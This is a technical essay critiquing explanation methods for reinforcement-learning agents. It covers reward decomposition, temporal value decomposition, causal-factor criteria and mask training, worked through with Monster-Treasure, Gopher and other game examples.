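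For example, in the world where the treasure and monster are on opposite sides, the treasure value for moving right might be 2 if the treasure is directly to the right and 0 if it is directly to the left, with both equally likely. With no inputs revealed, the average is 1. Revealing that the treasure is on the right raises it to 2, and so does revealing that the monster is on the left. Whichever is revealed first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The monster's position therefore gets half the credit even if the network doesn't use it.

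A state feature can also matter for the predicted return, for the agent's choice of action or for the return it actually obtains, and these need not coincide. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) concludes that dividing a value function among the features explains it only as a predictor, not how the agent behaves or performs. Dividing up the policy explains which features contribute to the decision, but not how they contribute to performance. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats behaviour and outcome separately. For behaviour, it measures how the probability of an action changes as features become known. For the outcome, it measures how the expected return changes when the agent acts on partial information in the one state under study and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

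### One total, many splits

Reward decomposition also has gaps that would remain if the agent's use of the state were fully known. One is that a total reward doesn't determine its parts. Given any split into channels R_c, pick functions f_c that cancel out and add them:

R′_c(s, a) = R_c(s, a) + f_c(s, a), where Σ_c f_c(s, a) = 0

The new channels have the same sum, so the action values and the best policy stay the same, but the component values and the explanations change. The convergence theorem for drQ holds for each split, so it can't be used to choose between them.

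Lin and colleagues list several splits of the Monster-Treasure reward r that would be useless as explanations:

- r/2 and r/2, so that both channels depend on everything
- r and 0, so that one channel is empty
- r + f and −f, where f is any function of the agent's position
- the monster's penalty plus half the treasure's reward in one channel, and the other half of the treasure's reward in the other

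A reward split that looks reasonable can also mislead. For example, we can start from the proper channels, then add 5 to channel one's reward for entering the right-hand cell and subtract 5 from channel two's.

| | Treasure | Monster | Channel one after the change | Channel two after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 7 | −5 |
| Left | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Right minus left | +2 | +2 | +7 | −3 |

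The agent behaves as before, and the total value of moving right is still 4 higher than that of moving left. But moving right used to be better on both channels, and now it appears to involve a trade-off. A user who thinks channel two is about the monster would conclude that the agent accepts some danger to get the treasure.

Designers can reasonably reply that they don't choose splits arbitrarily. The game's code gives a reward of 2 for the treasure and −2 for the monster, and no line of it gives 5 for entering a cell. The channels are named after events that anyone can check. But how finely to divide the reward is still an open question. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, whose standard reward has five natural parts. One of these is a "shaping" reward that guides the agent while it learns, and they split it further into the rocket's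 angle, its contact with the ground, its distance from the landing pad and its speed. If an action brings the rocket closer to the pad but makes it too fast, the two effects can cancel in a single shaping channel, and the RDX would then not show the trade-off.

The reply fails when no designer has named the channels and the agent has to learn them from the total reward. The agent then needs some other criterion for splitting the reward, and the resulting channels may not mean what a person would expect.

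Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, propose that an agent should be able to collect each reward without collecting the others. Let π_j be the policy that is best for channel j alone, and let U_i(π_j) be what channel i pays under that policy. They look for the split that maximises

Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j)

The first sum is large when each channel has substantial reward to collect, and the second is small when pursuing one channel's reward yields little from the others. Their network also can't produce channel rewards that cancel out, because in each state it multiplies the actual reward by positive fractions that add up to 1. With a total of 2, every channel gets between 0 and 2, so the change of +5 and −5 is impossible. However, the network can't separate rewards of opposite sign that occur together. If the agent lands on the treasure and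 the monster at once, the total is 0, so every channel gets 0.

Grimm and Singh tested the criterion on a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four channels, each corner got its own. With three, the two top corners shared a channel, and with two, each channel covered half the grid. All of these splits are sensible, and which one emerged depended on how many channels the researchers chose. In the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, the learned channels mostly gave reward in different regions of the screen. From such a channel, a user can learn where the agent expects to collect points, but not what it expects to collect them for. Training was also unstable. One run on the grid put all four corners into a single channel, so the team made four runs for each experiment and kept the one with the best score.

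Lin and colleagues' criterion is instead that each channel should depend on as little of the state as possible, and that no channel's part of the state may lie entirely inside another's. This rules out everything on their list, but not the change of +5 and −5. That change depends only on the agent's position and move, and the treasure and monster channels both depend on the agent's position already, so neither has to depend on any more of the state.

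Learned channels do drift in this way, though by much less than 5. For a step onto the treasure, Lin and colleagues' network predicted 1.85 for the treasure and 0.13 for the monster, where the true values are 2 and 0. In all four cases they report, the two channels' errors had opposite signs and nearly cancelled. Lu and colleagues' learned channels drift more steadily. For moves that earn nothing, one channel predicted about +0.3 and the other about −0.3.

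A constant error of 0.3 in a reward channel cancels out when one compares the single rewards of two actions. It doesn't cancel out when one compares long-term values, because an action that leads to a longer episode accumulates the error more times. Suppose the treasure channel is 0.3 too high on every move and the monster channel is 0.3 too low. In the earlier example with γ at 0.9, moving right ends the episode after one move, while moving up takes three.

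| | Treasure | Monster |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 + 0.3 = 2.30 | −0.30 |
| Up | 1.62 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.43 | −0.81 |
| Right minus up | −0.13 | +0.51 |

The correct RDX is +0.38 for the treasure and 0 for the monster. With the error, the agent appears to move right because of the monster and despite the treasure. The differences still add up to 0.38, so the error can't be detected from the agent's behaviour.

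### Near and distant rewards

A component value also adds up rewards that arrive at different times. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards are as follows.

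| Moves from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both paths give 4 points, and the drone goes down only because it gets some of them sooner that way. With one channel for coins and one for treasure, the RDX for down over up would be +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure, from which a reader might wrongly conclude that the drone values coins more than treasure.

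To get such a table from a trained agent, Towers and colleagues give the network N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N predict the reward at each of the next N moves, and the last covers everything after that, so the outputs still add up to the action value. The network learns the first output from the reward the agent receives. It learns each of the others from its own predictions in the next state, shifted by one place, because a reward four moves away now will be three moves away after the next move. Training on the sum alone did not produce the right sequence, because different sequences can have the same sum, just as different channel values can add up to the same total reward.

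The team retrained existing agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man in this way. The new agents came close to the old scores, and training ran about 10 percent slower. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine moves, and it spread the later predictions over several moves because their timing was less certain. In the submarine game Seaquest, the forecasts for firing and waiting differed only in that firing brought a gain immediately and waiting brought a similar gain slightly later. After that, the forecasts converged. A single action value would show a small preference for firing, but not that the choice made so little difference.

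In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, saliency maps for the next reward centred on the ball, while maps for the reward 40 moves ahead gave more weight to the bricks. The near and distant forecasts depended on different parts of the state, and a map for the whole value would have blended the two patterns. Lu and colleagues suspect that this kind of blending distorts saliency maps of Q-values.

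*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* describes a way to get a similar sequence without changing the agent. A separate program learns what the finished policy will collect up to the current move, up to the next one, and so on to some horizon. If Q_h is the expected discounted amount up to move h, the amount expected at move h itself is

O_h = (Q_h − Q_{h−1}) / γʰ

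Each Q_h is learned from the next shorter one, which makes it possible to prove convergence for tables one horizon at a time. The amounts can be rewards, rewards of one type or counts of an event, and in the last case O_h is the probability that the event happens at move h. Splitting by type and by time together gives

Q(s, a) = Σ_h γʰ Σ_c R_{h,c}(s, a)

where R_{h,c} is what channel c is expected to pay at move h.

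The method's test case is a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and deliver them before its fuel runs out. Traffic holds it up on one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi most likely makes the pickup at move 4 or 5 and the delivery at move 9 or 10. With 9 units, it most likely refuels first and makes the pickup from move 18 onwards. Since the two states differ only in fuel level, the comparison shows that one unit of fuel caused the change of plan. But the researchers chose to vary the fuel level. The method shows what follows from a given state and can't identify which feature of the state is responsible.

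The predicted probabilities were typically off by no more than two or three percentage points, but the largest errors ranged from 12 to 78 points depending on the event. Someone who asks about one decision can't know whether its error is among the large ones, so a low average error gives only limited assurance that a local explanation is accurate.

### Rewards that depend on each other

In many games, one reward becomes available only after another. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. Such links mean the rewards are not independent, but the rewards still add up, contrary to Lu and colleagues' claim that the links violate additivity.

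Suppose an agent can go left, where it picks up a key worth 1 point and two moves later opens a chest worth 10, or go right, where it gets a coin worth 3 and the episode ends. The chest opens only with the key. With γ at 0.9, the RDX for left over right is +1 for the key, +8.1 for the chest and −3 for the coin. These values are correct even though the chest reward depends on the key, because the chest component should include later rewards that follow from the first move.

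The explanation leaves out the fact that the key opens the chest, because only the key's reward has a channel. The MSX would consist of the chest's +8.1 against the coin's −3, because the chest alone outweighs the coin. Omitting the key is right as far as rewards go, since the agent would still go left if the key gave no reward, for 8.1 instead of 9.1. But if someone removed the key from the game, the chest would stay shut, and an agent that had learned the rules would go right.

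A learned split may hide the link completely. If one divides the three rewards between two channels, Grimm and Singh's formula gives 12.1 when the key and the chest share a channel and at most 10.1 otherwise, because an agent that pursues the chest can't avoid collecting the key. The result is one channel for "going left" that combines the key and the chest.

Splitting the values by time would show the key's point first and the chest's points two moves later. The split would look the same if the chest had no lock and was just further along the same path. To tell the two games apart, one has to remove the key and see whether the chest's value drops.

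## Theory: a causal model of the choice and the criteria its factors must meet

Removing the key shows whether the chest depends on it, but an experimenter has to know beforehand that the key is worth removing. Lu and colleagues want the agent to find the relevant parts of the state on its own while it learns. They assume a causal model in which only some factors affect the choice. They then list the properties those factors should have and train masks to select parts of the state with those properties.

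### Causal and non-causal factors

The model describes a single move. It divides whatever lies behind the state into causal factors, α, and non-causal factors, β. (In the update rules above, α was the learning rate.) The state S, the action A and the reward R follow from three equations:

S := f_S(α, β, U_S)

A := f_A(α, U_A)

R := f_R(α, A, U_R)

The U terms are independent background variables representing randomness. The functions are unknown, and f_A is the policy the agent has to learn. Both kinds of factor affect the state, but only the causal ones appear in the equations for action and reward. Intervening on β therefore changes the state but not the action or reward.

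In the Atari game Gopher, for example, the agent controls a farmer who guards carrots against a gopher that tunnels up to them. Hitting the gopher earns a reward of 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15. The state is the screen image. The positions of the farmer, the gopher and the holes are causal factors because the rewards depend on them. The score shown on the screen is a non-causal factor because painting different digits there would not change what any move earns.

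In an extended version of the model, each reward channel c has its own subset of the causal factors, and these subsets may overlap. A mask for channel c selects a sub-state s_c, which should contain that channel's factors.

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used α and β in this way to explain image classifiers. In its model, the factors produce an image and the image produces the classifier's output. Lu and colleagues draw an arrow straight from the factors to the action, although an agent sees only the state, not the factors. A real network can react to anything in the image, including the digits of the score, but Lu and colleagues' model assumes that it can't.

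### What the factors must satisfy

The causal factors should be independent of the non-causal ones, so that an intervention on β leaves them unchanged:

P(α | do(β)) = P(α)

Training for this invariance requires naming at least one non-causal factor in advance. For the Atari games, Lu and colleagues name the displayed score.

Each sub-state should also be sufficient for its reward, which means that it predicts the channel's reward as well as the whole state does:

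H(r_c | s_c, a) = H(r_c | s, a)

(In causal discovery, "causal sufficiency" means something else, the absence of unmeasured common causes.)

The factors should be sufficient for the action as well. Lu and colleagues give no formula for this, but the natural counterpart is

H(a | α) = H(a | s)

They point out that choosing well may require different information from predicting rewards. In the locked chest example, suppose collecting the key gives no reward. Whether the chest gives a reward on the next move depends on whether the agent is beside it and holds the key. An uncollected key's location doesn't affect the next reward, but the agent needs to know it to decide which way to go.

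The two kinds of sufficiency differ even in Monster-Treasure. The treasure reward for the next move depends only on where the agent and the treasure are, but the treasure channel's component value also depends on where the monster is. In the earlier example, moving left into the monster ends the episode, so the treasure's component value for that move is 0. If the monster were in a far corner, the agent could move left and then turn round to fetch the treasure, so the component value of moving left would be 1.62, the same as for moving up.

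A sub-state should be sparse, holding as little as possible beyond what sufficiency needs. Lu and colleagues express this as lost information. The less one can reconstruct of the full state from the sub-states, the better:

maximise Σ_c H(s | s_c)

Finally, the sub-states of different channels should be orthogonal. In words, the requirement is that one channel's sub-state should reveal little or nothing about another channel's reward. For training, Lu and colleagues replace this with an approximation, that the sub-states should share little information with each other:

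minimise Σ_{c≠d} I(s_c; s_d)

### Where the requirements come from

The criteria of sparseness and sufficiency for reward come from Lin and colleagues, who define a *minimal sufficient supporting sub-state*. This is the selection of state variables with the smallest H(s_c) among those that minimize H(r_c | s_c, a). The minimum of H(r_c | s_c, a) need not be 0, because a reward can be partly random. Choosing the smallest H(s_c) is equivalent to sparseness. The state determines the sub-state, so H(s | s_c) = H(s) − H(s_c), and minimizing H(s_c) therefore maximizes H(s | s_c).

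Orthogonality is stricter than Lin and colleagues' rule that no sub-state may lie entirely inside another. They expect sub-states to have some overlap, such as the agent's position in Monster-Treasure.

Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022) combined invariance, sufficiency and independence in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, to make image classifiers work in unfamiliar surroundings. If all the giraffes in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a giraffe. In their model, causal factors such as the animal's head and neck influence both the image and its label, while non-causal factors such as the background influence only the image. The causal factors should be separate from the non-causal ones, independent of each other, and sufficient to explain the whole dependence between image and label.

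Lv and colleagues base these properties on two principles. The *common cause principle*, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, holds that if two variables are statistically dependent, some variable influences both and explains the dependence, so that they become independent once its value is known. Images and labels are dependent, so the causal factors must be the variable that explains their dependence, and Lv and colleagues derive sufficiency from this. The *independent causal mechanisms principle* holds that the way one variable responds to its causes neither influences nor gives information about the way another responds to its own. They derive the independence of the factors from this second principle.

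The first principle suits rewards in a video game quite well, because the positions stored in the game's memory produce both the screen image and the points. It suits the agent's actions less well, because the agent chooses them based on the image, which makes the image one of their causes.

The second principle is about mechanisms and doesn't imply that the factors themselves are independent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the rule for eating pills and the rule for eating ghosts could be separate pieces of code that a programmer can change one at a time. But the state of the ghosts still depends on which pills the player has eaten, so the ghosts' state and the pills' state are correlated. Independence of the factors is therefore a further assumption. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), a survey of causal methods for classifiers, separates the methods that make this assumption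 from those that let the factors influence each other. Lu and colleagues use a milder version of the assumption, in which orthogonality applies between the channels' sub-states and not between every pair of factors.

Because nobody can observe the true causal factors, Lv and colleagues don't expect to recover them and instead use a stand-in, a representation trained to have the same properties. That may be good enough for a classifier, because one can test whether the classifier works in new surroundings, but an explanation has to identify the right factors.

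### Monster-Treasure in bits

In Monster-Treasure the ideal sub-states are known, so one can check whether they meet the requirements. Suppose the agent, the monster and the treasure each occupy one of the 16 cells with equal probability, independently of each other. Each position then carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the state carries 12. (The real game puts them on different cells, which lowers the total to 11.7 bits.)

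The ideal sub-state for the treasure channel consists of the positions of the agent and the treasure. It holds 8 bits and discards the monster's 4. The ideal sub-state for the monster channel also holds 8 bits and discards the treasure's 4. Together they make up the whole state, so the information they share is

I = 8 + 8 − 12 = 4 bits

which is the agent's position.

To see what happens without those 4 bits, suppose also that the agent moves at random and the grid wraps round, so a step off one edge leads to the opposite side. The agent lands on the treasure one time in 16, and the entropy of the treasure reward is 0.34 bits.

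| Positions the treasure channel keeps | Bits kept | Uncertainty left about its reward | Bits shared with the monster's ideal sub-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, treasure and monster | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Agent and treasure | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Treasure only | 4 | 0.34 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |

Without the agent's position, the treasure's position is useless, and the best available prediction would be 2/16, or 0.125, for every move. So with masks that keep or drop whole positions, perfect orthogonality would rule out sufficiency. Lu and colleagues accept that some overlap is inevitable here and encourage orthogonality where possible.

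The conflict comes from their approximation, not from their verbal requirement. The monster's sub-state gives no information about the treasure reward, because the agent's chance of landing on the treasure is still 1 in 16 once the positions of the agent and the monster are known. By the verbal requirement, the ideal masks are therefore already perfectly orthogonal. One of the two training objectives that Lin and colleagues propose is closer to this requirement. It maximises H(r_c | s_d, a), the uncertainty that remains about one channel's reward given another channel's sub-state and the action. For the ideal masks this is 0.34 bits, the maximum possible.

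The conflict also disappears if a sub-state can hold something other than whole coordinates. The treasure's position relative to the agent, such as "one cell to the right", takes only 4 bits on the wrapped grid and is enough to predict the treasure reward. The monster's relative position also takes 4 bits and is enough to predict the penalty. Because the three original positions are independent and uniform, the two relative positions are also independent. These sub-states would be sufficient and half the size, and they would share no information. No mask over the six coordinates can produce them, but a network that transforms the state before masking could. For images, Lu and colleagues apply their masks to features learned by a network.

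### Why good predictors need not be causes

Entropy and mutual information measure how well one variable predicts another. In Gopher, birds sometimes fly across the screen. Suppose a bird appeared exactly when the gopher came above ground, and always directly over it. A sub-state with the farmer and the bird would then predict the reward for hitting the gopher as well as one with the farmer and the gopher.

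None of the information measures would exclude the bird. Sparseness counts against a mask that keeps both animals but doesn't determine which one to drop. If the bird took up less of the screen than the other animal, a mask over the bird would score better, since training penalises the total size of a mask. Orthogonality doesn't help either, as long as the bird carries no information about the holes. Invariance would help, but only if someone already knew that the bird was non-causal and varied it during training.

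The causal model excludes such a bird because it assumes that α and β are independent, but they may not be independent in the game.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a measure that would separate the two animals. *Information flow* has the same form as mutual information but uses probabilities under intervention:

I(X → Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

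In one of their examples, two variables both copy the result of a fair coin toss. Their mutual information is 1 bit because each predicts the other perfectly, but the flow between them is 0 because setting one has no effect on the other. The gopher and the bird are like these two copies, in that adding or removing the bird doesn't change the reward for a blow at the gopher. The flow from the bird to the reward is therefore 0, however well the bird predicts the reward.

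The same measure can distinguish agents that always behave alike. Suppose the gopher and the bird are present together half the time and both absent the other half, and consider three agents that decide whether to strike. The first strikes whenever the gopher is present. The second strikes if both animals are present, holds back if neither is, and would strike with probability one half if it saw only one. The third strikes whenever the bird is present. The table shows the flow from the gopher to the strike, with the bird held at a set value.

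| Agent | Mutual information between gopher and strike | Information flow from gopher to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the gopher | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Follows both, tosses a coin if they disagree | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Follows the bird | 1 bit | 0 |

Ay and Polani work out the first two rows for abstract variables. Only an intervention that separates the two animals reveals the difference, as with the monster and the treasure on opposite sides.

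O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also start from information flow as their measure of how much a factor influences a classifier. They prove that in their model it equals ordinary mutual information, which is much easier to estimate. The proof relies on the factors being independent, which their method ensures by drawing them independently at random and generating images from them. Lu and colleagues can't assume the same equality holds, because their masks select from states that the agent met while playing, where two objects may appear together for reasons unrelated to the reward.

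A more recent method puts interventions into the criteria themselves. Sufficiency and sparseness together resemble the *information bottleneck*, a standard technique for compressing a variable X into a summary T that still predicts a target Y. It minimises

I(X; T) − λ I(Y; T)

where λ sets how much prediction counts against compression. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace the second term with the *causal information gain*, which is how much the uncertainty about Y falls when someone sets T instead of observing it:

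I(X; T) − λ I_c(Y | do(T))

One of their tests simulates mice with possible mutations at four places in a gene. Mutations at the first two places each raise body mass, and together they raise it by much more than the sum of their separate effects. A mutation at the third place weakens this extra effect. The fourth mutation has no effect on body mass but still predicts it, like the bird, because 30 percent of one strain and 70 percent of the other carry it, and the strains differ in mass for other reasons. With all the weight on the causal term, the new method found the correct summary, which ignores the fourth place, in 95 percent of runs. It did so in 98 percent of runs in a simpler test with confounding. The ordinary bottleneck failed in both tests. In a test without confounding, where the two methods coincide, the success rate was 100 percent.

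The improvement requires either the results of interventions or measurements of a set of variables that accounts for the confounding, which for the mice was the strain. Interventions are easier in a game than in biology, because an experimenter can edit the game's memory to move the gopher without moving the bird. Simoes and colleagues tested only small problems with discrete variables.

### Whether the true factors can be found at all

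Even without a misleading bird, independence may be too weak a condition to determine the factors. If two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, both follow the standard bell curve, then the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. If one program can generate images from z₁ and z₂, another can generate the same images, equally often, from the mixtures, so someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair is the real one.

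Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this also holds for distributions other than the bell curve. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. Observations alone therefore cannot guarantee a *disentangled* representation, in which each learned feature corresponds to one real factor. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help.

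Monster-Treasure has a similar ambiguity. On the wrapped grid, the positions of the agent, the monster and the treasure are three independent factors of 4 bits each. The agent's position and the positions of the monster and the treasure relative to the agent are also three independent factors of 4 bits each, so independence gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. They found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

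The theorem assumes that the learner sees only observations and that any process could have generated them. Success may still be possible when there is further information or when the real process has a helpful structure. Lu and colleagues' method has both to some extent, because rewards provide supervision and a mask over named coordinates can't mix them. Q-Mask, the version that receives each channel's reward, has stronger supervision than R-Mask, which receives only the total. But the theorem implies that orthogonality can't do much by itself. If the masks find the right factors, it will be mainly because of the rewards and the designer's description of the state.

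Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a positive result for a setting with that kind of help. Their agent observes a list of state variables, but may learn only at the end of an episode how much it has earned. They model the unseen reward at each step as

r_t = g(C_s ⊙ s_t, C_a ⊙ a_t, ε_t)

where C_s and C_a are masks of zeros and ones over the state and the action, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε_t is noise. They conclude that the masks, the function g and the rewards at each step are all *identifiable*, meaning that the observed data determine them.

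For the proof, they write g as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and action, plus noise. The total reward for an episode is then the same weighted sum, with each function added up over all steps. Everything in that equation except the weights and the noise is observable, so the weights can be found by regression over many episodes. They indicate which variables affect the reward. The same procedure, applied to the next state instead of the total reward, shows how the state variables affect each other.

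The result requires additive noise that is independent from step to step, a causal structure that does not change over time, and no unmeasured variable that influences two of the measured ones. The data must also be *faithful*, meaning that variables are statistically independent only where the causal structure requires it.

A bird that always accompanies the gopher would violate faithfulness. The gopher causes the reward, but its position adds nothing to the prediction of the reward once the bird's position is known. Many solutions to the regression may then fit the data equally well, and the penalty on large weights selects one of them. That solution need not be correct. If the bird and the gopher enter through identical functions, it gives each of them half the weight, although only the gopher is the cause.

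The proof also concerns the total reward, which it divides by time rather than by type. In Monster-Treasure the total depends on all six coordinates, so the correct mask would keep all six and would not show that the treasure's coordinates belong to one reward and the monster's to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore give some reason to trust masks when each channel's reward is known and the state is a list of variables, but much less when the agent has to learn the channels from the total or the state is an image.

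### One set of factors for the action and the reward

The causal model uses the same α in the equations for the action and the reward, so it assumes that the agent attends to whatever actually earns reward. A good agent may do so, but people often ask for an explanation because they suspect that this agent doesn't. Treating the two influences separately gives four possibilities: a factor may affect only the action, only the reward, both, or neither.

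| | Influences the reward | Does not influence the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Influences the action** | The gopher, for an agent that watches it | The bird, for an agent that follows it |
| **Does not influence the action** | A hole that the agent overlooks | The displayed score, for an agent that ignores it |

An explanation should reveal the agent's faults, which here are overlooking the hole and following the bird. The hole and the bird could both count as causal factors, since a function may ignore some of its inputs, but the explanation would then present them in the same way as the gopher. To show the faults, the model would need one set of factors for the action and another for the reward, and someone would have to compare the two sets.

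The two sets can differ even in a faultless agent. For example, the position of the uncollected key affects the action but not the next reward. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by giving their policy every variable that affects the reward, directly or through later states.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an explanation to come from the classifier's output, not from the true classes. If a classifier mistakes grass for giraffes, their causal factors should include the grass. The equivalent for an agent would be to look for the factors that influence its actions, whether or not they earn any reward.

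R-Mask, by contrast, learns its masks by predicting rewards, while the agent still chooses from the full state. In the world where the monster and the treasure are always on opposite sides, the mask could keep the treasure's coordinates while the agent's network relies on the monster's, since both predict the treasure reward equally well. The explanation would then be right about what the reward depends on but wrong about what the agent uses. In Q-Mask, the agent computes its values from the sub-states, so information that the masks remove can't influence its choice. The agent may still ignore some of what they keep.

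Only the requirement of sufficiency for the action could expose a mismatch, but it is easy to meet for the causal factors as a whole. In Monster-Treasure, the two ideal sub-states together contain all six coordinates, so α is the entire state and β is empty. The requirement therefore holds for every possible agent, including one that chases the monster. Lu and colleagues use a stricter check, which they call *fidelity*. They compute each channel's values from its own sub-state alone and count how often the agent's choice stays the same. If an agent's treasure values depend on the monster's coordinates, this check removes those coordinates from the treasure channel, and at least some of the agent's choices would probably change.

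## From criteria to training: learning masks over the state

The criteria for causal factors are statements about entropy and interventions, but nobody can compute the exact entropy of a game's screen images. Lu and colleagues therefore replace each criterion with a *loss*, a number that a neural network learns to reduce by adjusting its weights. Each loss can be calculated from a small batch of recorded moves.

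In the Atari games, a network called the *encoder* first turns the screen into a grid of features, ψ(s). For each channel c, a mask network then computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature. Multiplying the features by their weights gives the sub-state:

s_c = m_c(s) ⊙ ψ(s)

The mask changes from frame to frame because it has to follow moving objects. In Monster-Treasure, the third number is always the monster's horizontal coordinate, so the mask can stay fixed, and Lin and colleagues learn a single set of six weights.

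A mask over features is less precise than it looks, because each feature depends on a whole patch of the image. With Lu and colleagues' filter sizes, that patch is 36 by 36 pixels in an 84 by 84 image, so a mask that keeps one cell of the feature grid can let through information from 18 percent of the screen.

### Making the encoder ignore the score

The invariance loss should make the encoder ignore whatever a person has labelled non-causal, which in the Atari games is the displayed score. It uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (how far it is shifted). The phases carry most of what a viewer recognises, such as shapes and their positions, while the amplitudes carry lower-level properties such as contrast.

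Let A(s) be the amplitudes of frame s. Lu and colleagues pick a second frame s′ at random from a set of frames without the score display and blend the two sets of amplitudes:

Â = (1 − λ)A(s) + λA(s′)

where λ is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. They combine Â with the original phases of s, turn the result back into an image s_blend, and train the encoder to give both images similar features:

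maximise cos(ψ(s), ψ(s_blend))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists of features are proportional to each other.

The procedure comes from Lv and colleagues, who blend each picture with any other training picture. They want a classifier to ignore style, such as whether a picture is a photograph or a sketch, and style affects the amplitudes of the whole picture. A score display, however, is an object in one place, and the phases record where it is. Whether blending removes it depends on what else is in the frame.

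For example, a frame might have four pixels in a row, with the score in the first, the gopher in the third and black elsewhere. The frame without a score contains only a gopher of the same brightness, which can be in any position.

| Original brightness | After blending with λ = 0.5 | After blending with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1, gopher 2 | Score 0.5, gopher 2 | Score 0, gopher 2 |
| Score 2, gopher 1 | Score 1.5, gopher 0.5 | Score 1, gopher 0 |

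If the score is dimmer than the gopher, blending fades the score, as intended. If the score is brighter, a full blend erases the gopher and leaves half of the score, so the encoder would learn to ignore the gopher instead. These results follow from the formula, not from an experiment. The effect should be less extreme in real frames, which have thousands of pixels and share most of their background, but blending may still change more than the score.

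An encoder could also get a perfect cosine similarity by producing the same features for every image. Lv and colleagues' version of the loss prevents this by rescaling each feature to the same spread across a batch of images before the comparison, and by penalising correlations between different features. Lu and colleagues' version needs another loss to make the encoder keep useful information.

### Predicting rewards from what the mask keeps

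In R-Mask, each channel has a small network that predicts a reward r̂_c from the channel's sub-state and the action. The agent knows only the total reward r, so the sufficiency loss compares r with the sum of the predictions:

L_sum = (Σ_c r̂_c(s_c, a) − r)²

RD2, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses the same loss. They point out that a sub-state is always sufficient for its own predicted reward, because the network computes the prediction from that sub-state alone. So we can't tell from the loss whether r̂_c is the treasure reward or some mixture. One channel could predict the entire reward while the others predict 0. Lu and colleagues suggest preventing this with a further objective, such as maximising the information each sub-state shares with its own predicted reward.

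The loss is also weaker than the entropy criterion because predicting the average minimises squared error. Suppose one feature shows whether a move always earns 0 or has an equal chance of earning +1 or −1. The average is 0 either way, so a mask can drop the feature without increasing the error, even though the feature reduces uncertainty about the reward.

Q-Mask receives each channel's true reward, so it doesn't need L_sum. It learns component values directly from the sub-states:

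Q_c(s_c, a) ← (1 − η)Q_c(s_c, a) + η[r_c + γQ_c(s′_c, a*)]

Here a* is the next action with the highest total over all channels, and η is the learning rate, which Lu and colleagues write as α, the symbol they also use for the causal factors. The update is the drQ rule with sub-states in place of full states. drQ's convergence guarantee requires every channel to receive the full state, so the guarantee does not apply to Q-Mask.

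The loss of accuracy can be large even with ideal masks. In the earlier Monster-Treasure state, moving left into the monster should have a treasure value of 0. But the ideal treasure mask hides the monster, so the channel must give the same value wherever the monster is. If the monster is equally likely to be in any of the 14 free cells, that value is about 13/14 of 1.62, or 1.50. The agent still moves right, because the value of moving right is 2 and the value of moving left is −0.50. But the treasure component of the RDX for right over left is now +0.50 instead of the correct +2. R-Mask and Q-Mask therefore need different masks, yet Lu and colleagues judge both by the same ideal ones.

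### From lost information to a smaller mask

Lu and colleagues define sparseness as information loss, a measure from Geiger and Kubin's *On the Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2011). Suppose a system turns an input X into an output Y. If we sort the possible inputs into groups, we can measure how much more information X gives about the group than Y does. The information loss is the largest such difference over all possible groupings, and Geiger and Kubin proved that it equals H(X | Y). For a mask, X is the state s and Y is the sub-state s_c, so the loss is H(s | s_c).

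Four steps lead from there to something a network can minimise.

1. As shown earlier, maximising H(s | s_c) amounts to minimising H(s_c), because the state determines the sub-state.

2. Multiplying a continuous variable by a constant m changes its entropy by log m. Lin and colleagues apply this rule to each feature l and its weight:

   H(s_c) ≈ H(ψ(s)) + Σ_l log m_{c,l}(s)

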